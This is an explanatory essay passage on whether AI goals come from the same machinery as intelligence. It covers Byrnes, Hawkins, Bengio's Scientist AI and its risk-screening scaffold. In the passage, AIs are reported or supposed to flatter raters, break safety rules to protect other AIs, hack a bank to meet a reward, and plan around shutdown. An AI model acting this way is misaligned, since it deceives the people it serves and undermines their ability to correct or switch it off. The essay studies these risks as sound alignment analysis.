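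The idea has held up fairly well as a claim about classification. For instance, the scoring network behind InstructGPT learned from examples which replies people would prefer. But recognising what is good is a kind of perception, and a system can do it without wanting to do good. Byrnes gives the example of high-functioning sociopaths, who can correctly say what is honourable or just but are not motivated by it. A learned moral sense would make an AI safer only if it also governed what the AI did.

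The training examples also have to be right. A commenter on Slate Star Codex, Angra Mainyu, pointed out that most people have some false moral beliefs, so training an AI on their judgements would be like teaching it that bats are birds and penguins are not. Another commenter, Izaak, asked what would happen if neo-Nazis did the teaching. Alexander answered that making sure neo-Nazis weren't the first to build such an AI sounded "gratifyingly easy" compared with the original problem.

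Alexander also hoped that an AI with a human-like mixture of desires would be no more obsessive than people are. If it wanted paperclips the way people want sex, it might make plenty of them without sacrificing everything else. This depends on copying the human incentive system, which he said he didn't really understand. Having many desires does not by itself make an agent moderate. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, describes an imaginary AI that wants 200 different things, adds them up into one score and always does whatever it expects to score highest. It would pursue that total as relentlessly as a paperclip maximiser pursues paperclips. People are more moderate partly because satisfying a desire weakens it for a while, as when a mouse that has drunk enough stops licking for water, and an engineer would have to build that in as well.

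### If the machinery is shared

If a good predictor needs only some further training to become an agent, agents will follow soon after good predictors, perhaps with no separate invention in between to serve as a warning. The AI record fits this fairly well. Within about three years of GPT-4, developers had turned language models into agents that could do hours of skilled work.

The agents' goals would then come from training, and no one would have written them down. In his September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suggests how this happens. Language models learn to imitate text written by people with goals, so they reproduce those goals along with the other patterns in the text. Reinforcement learning then adds more goals. For example, training on human approval rewards whatever the raters like without specifying what that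 is, so a model may learn to flatter them. Bengio thinks self-preservation could arise in both ways, because it is a common theme in human writing and because staying in operation helps with almost any task.

Bengio offers these explanations as hypotheses, and they are hard to tell apart. Peer preservation, in which an AI breaks safety rules to protect other AIs, fits imitation better. *AI Safety* (2026) notes that such behaviour doesn't seem rational for achieving the user's goal, and suggests that the model may have picked up a human drive from its training text. Still, a model could act like a loyal colleague in a story without having any lasting loyalty, so the behaviour alone doesn't show that the model has such a drive.

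Learned goals would also be hard to correct by hand. The maze-solving network tracked the cheese in several ways. If an unwanted goal were similarly duplicated, a developer could remove one copy and miss another.

But shared machinery also has an advantage for alignment. Developers can connect a goal to the concept of honesty that a network has already learned from text, whereas the programmers in Bostrom's picture would have to define honesty in code. The developers would still have to check that training had made the network pursue honesty and not merely the appearance of it.

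### If wanting needs its own part

An engineer who thinks agency needs a separate part can hope to build AI without that part. Jeff Hawkins makes this argument in *A Thousand Brains*. He thinks the neocortex learns a model of the world that "by itself has no goals or values". As Byrnes paraphrases him, a machine built like the cortex would be as harmless as a map on a table, because greed and the urge to survive come from older parts of the brain that Hawkins isn't trying to copy.

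Byrnes agrees with much of the neuroscience but replies in *Two subsystems* that nobody plans to build only a cortex. Hawkins also expects future AIs to have something that steers them, and their safety will depend on how people build it. Byrnes also finds an inconsistency in the book. Hawkins describes "us", the intelligent model in the neocortex, as trapped with an ignorant old brain that could ruin our plans for a better future, but if the neocortex has no goals, it can't have such plans.

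Byrnes's reply is convincing about complete AIs, but it leaves open whether a cortex-like learner would be harmless on its own. That probably depends on what it has learned. A map of a city doesn't specify a destination, but Qin and colleagues found that a model that has learned to predict programmers' commands can fix some bugs without any reward. So a developer who wants a predictor without goals has to be careful about the data as well as the drives.

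### Bengio's predictor without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed such a predictor in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without pursuing anything in it. One part would produce theories to explain data, and the other would use the theories to answer questions with probabilities. It could help human scientists, check the actions of AI agents and assist with research on safer AI. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues at LawZero treat agency as a matter of degree. They say agency depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the means a system has of affecting the world. They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

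The 2026 version centres on a Predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it outputs 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. Developers would first label its training data, marking measurements and proven results as facts and nearly everything else only as a record that someone said it. A language model trained on many stories about robots resisting shutdown may continue a new story in the same way, whereas the Predictor would treat those stories as evidence about what people write.

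The Scientist AI's training would also ignore the effects of its answers. LawZero gives the example of a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who has to forecast the result. He can make sure he is right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. A predictor could learn a similar trick if its developers released its forecasts and then scored them by what happened next. The Scientist AI's developers would score it only against a fixed set of data, so changing the world would not improve its score.

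A separate program, the scaffold, decides whether to release an answer. It asks the Predictor how likely some specified harm is if the answer goes out and how likely it is otherwise. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, compare the two in log-odds:

excess risk = ln[p / (1 − p)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Here p is the probability of harm if the scaffold releases the answer, and p₀ is the probability if it doesn't. If someone asks whether a certain recipe would produce a deadly toxin, and releasing the answer raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 30%, the excess risk is about 6.1. The scaffold would withhold the answer if its limit were below that. A hurricane forecast might give a 30% chance of deaths whether or not the scaffold releases it. Its excess risk would be zero, so the scaffold could release it.

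The Predictor estimates these risks itself, so one that underestimated harm could get past its own guardrail. Bengio and colleagues argue that causing a large disaster would usually take many such errors that fitted together, and that training is unlikely to produce this pattern by accident. They prove the following bound under stated assumptions:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, they imagine grouping all possible Predictors by their training scores. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, before training makes some Predictors more likely than others. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

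The proof doesn't supply those numbers. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because dangerous patterns are rare, and that C is small because nothing in the training rewards causing harm. Both arguments are reasonable, but R would be very hard to measure. A network with random weights almost never predicts well, so researchers couldn't generate good predictors at random and count the dangerous ones. C matters even more, because it has to cover any tendency of training to produce hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in language, which their method of making the Predictor explain itself would miss.

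The guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. The paper also specifies what data labelling must achieve but doesn't give a finished method. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, the money, in Canadian dollars, will fund the next phase of the work, including more researchers and computing power. LawZero says its assumptions would benefit from empirical testing. As of 2026, the Scientist AI is a detailed proposal supported by a mathematical argument, but not yet by the performance of a large working system.

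If the Predictor works, it will support the engineer's view that a system can understand the world very well without wanting anything. But it would not be hard to turn into an agent. A program could give it a hundred possible commands, ask how likely each one is to fix a bug, run the most likely one and repeat. Bengio and colleagues accept this and want any agency to be in scaffolding code that people can read and audit. That is better than a goal hidden in billions of weights, but people can still write a bad goal in readable code.

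### If a learner takes its values from a separate source

On the intermediate view, the people who design the source of values have the most important job in AI safety. Byrnes divides the drives they might include into those that intelligence requires (such as curiosity), other human drives, and new ones a programmer might invent. He expects developers to include the drives that intelligence requires and some invented ones, but to leave out the social instincts behind sympathy, guilt and fairness. These instincts don't seem necessary for intelligence, since high-functioning sociopaths can make elaborate plans and understand science. No one knows in detail how the brain produces these social instincts, and developers who want quick results have little reason to wait to find out.

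Invented drives are tempting because they work at first. Suppose a company rewards an AI for increasing a bank balance. While the AI is fairly weak, it may earn money the way its owners intended. When it becomes more capable, it may discover that borrowing money or hacking the bank's website raises the balance faster. The reward was wrong from the start, but the flaw didn't show while the AI was weak. Byrnes adds that a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants would be an obvious choice, but that nobody knows how to implement it.

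Bengio and colleagues call a badly chosen goal misspecification and compare it to a law with loopholes. They distinguish it from misgeneralisation, in which the designers reward the right thing but the system learns to pursue something else that coincided with it in training. The maze network that often went to the corner instead of the cheese is a harmless example. Byrnes's account of the brain suggests how a more serious case could arise. If innate circuits signal that someone approves of us, learned predictors will come to associate that signal with whatever thoughts precede it. These might include thoughts of helping people, but also thoughts of deceiving them to look helpful. Designers would therefore need to know what the system would learn from the source, as well as design the source carefully.

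Byrnes may be too pessimistic about what developers will leave out. Companies already train language models to behave in ways people approve of, though he was writing about future AIs that work like brains. But approval is a poor substitute for sympathy, because flattery can win approval without it. Copying all the human drives wouldn't solve the problem either, since Byrnes's list of social instincts includes jealousy and a desire for status.

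### The pressure to add agency

Even if developers could leave motivation out, they might not want to. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that AIs built as tools would lose out to agents. Agents are more useful commercially because they can act without waiting for a person to read their advice and decide what to do. Branwen also thought agents would become more intelligent, because they could choose what to observe, what to calculate and which experiments to run. A commenter on Alexander's post, dragnubbit, wrote the same year that if an AI lacked motivation or goals, people could "supply those items quite easily" and would certainly do so.

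They were right about what companies would do. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the leading AI companies were increasingly focused on building agents that could act, plan and pursue goals. By September 2026, Bengio listed training in tool use and in interacting with people as a normal part of how companies make their most advanced models.

The evidence that agency increases a system's intelligence is more mixed. Reinforcement learning helps language models reason to correct answers, and a model that chooses its next line of thought is selecting its own calculations, much as Branwen predicted. But the K2 Team's agent gained more on one benchmark from imitating good examples than from reinforcement learning. Bengio and colleagues argue that scientific discovery doesn't require an agent, because a predictor could estimate which experiment would be most informative and people could run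 it. That would keep the predictor from pursuing goals in the laboratory, but a competitor whose AI ran its own experiments might well get results sooner.

The Scientist AI proposal partly accounts for this pressure, since one intended use is to check agents that other people have built. In an example from *AI Safety*, an agent wants to install a software patch. The Predictor forecasts the likely consequences, and the system then allows the patch, asks for further checks or human approval, or blocks it. But the same commercial pressure would affect where people set the limits, because a strict guardrail would often interrupt a useful agent and give the agent's owners a reason to relax it.

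### Doing the work of a drive without having it

An AI's safety could depend on what the AI does, however it does it. The argument so far has mostly assumed that safety depends instead on whether the AI has something like a human drive. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent* uses curiosity to argue for the first view. People and animals investigate things because they feel curious, and people enjoy it. A machine could instead decide what to investigate by estimating the value of information, which is how much finding something out would improve its decisions.

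Suppose a robot notices a discoloured patch of ground. If similar patches have hidden something worth 1,000 points one time in 200, digging gains 5 points on average. The robot should dig if digging uses up 3 points, and move on if it uses up 10. It can also learn from experience that some kinds of oddity are often useful in ways no one could have foreseen, and set aside time for them. It doesn't need to enjoy discovery to do any of this. The page makes the same argument about boredom, which keeps people from getting stuck in a routine. A machine could calculate how long to keep trying new options before settling on the best one it had found.

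Byrnes agrees in part, since he thinks a mind needs an innate curiosity drive only early in its learning. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* goes further and speculates that a superintelligence that started with such a drive and could redesign itself might replace the drive with a more efficient calculation. It concedes that language models might come to value some useful habits for their own sake, as people do, though probably not the same habits.

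If the argument is right, it weakens Alexander's hope that a brain-like perceiver would grow into an agent with human-like wants. People have curiosity, friendship and a sense of fairness partly because these were useful to their ancestors, and a machine might get the same benefits in other ways. For example, it could cooperate only as long as cooperation was useful to it.

It also weakens Hawkins's reassurance. A machine with no hypothalamus may not fear death, but it could still act to keep itself running. Bostrom illustrated this with tax returns, which people file to avoid trouble, although no one has an innate drive to file them. An AI with a task to finish could similarly treat being switched off as an obstacle to plan around.
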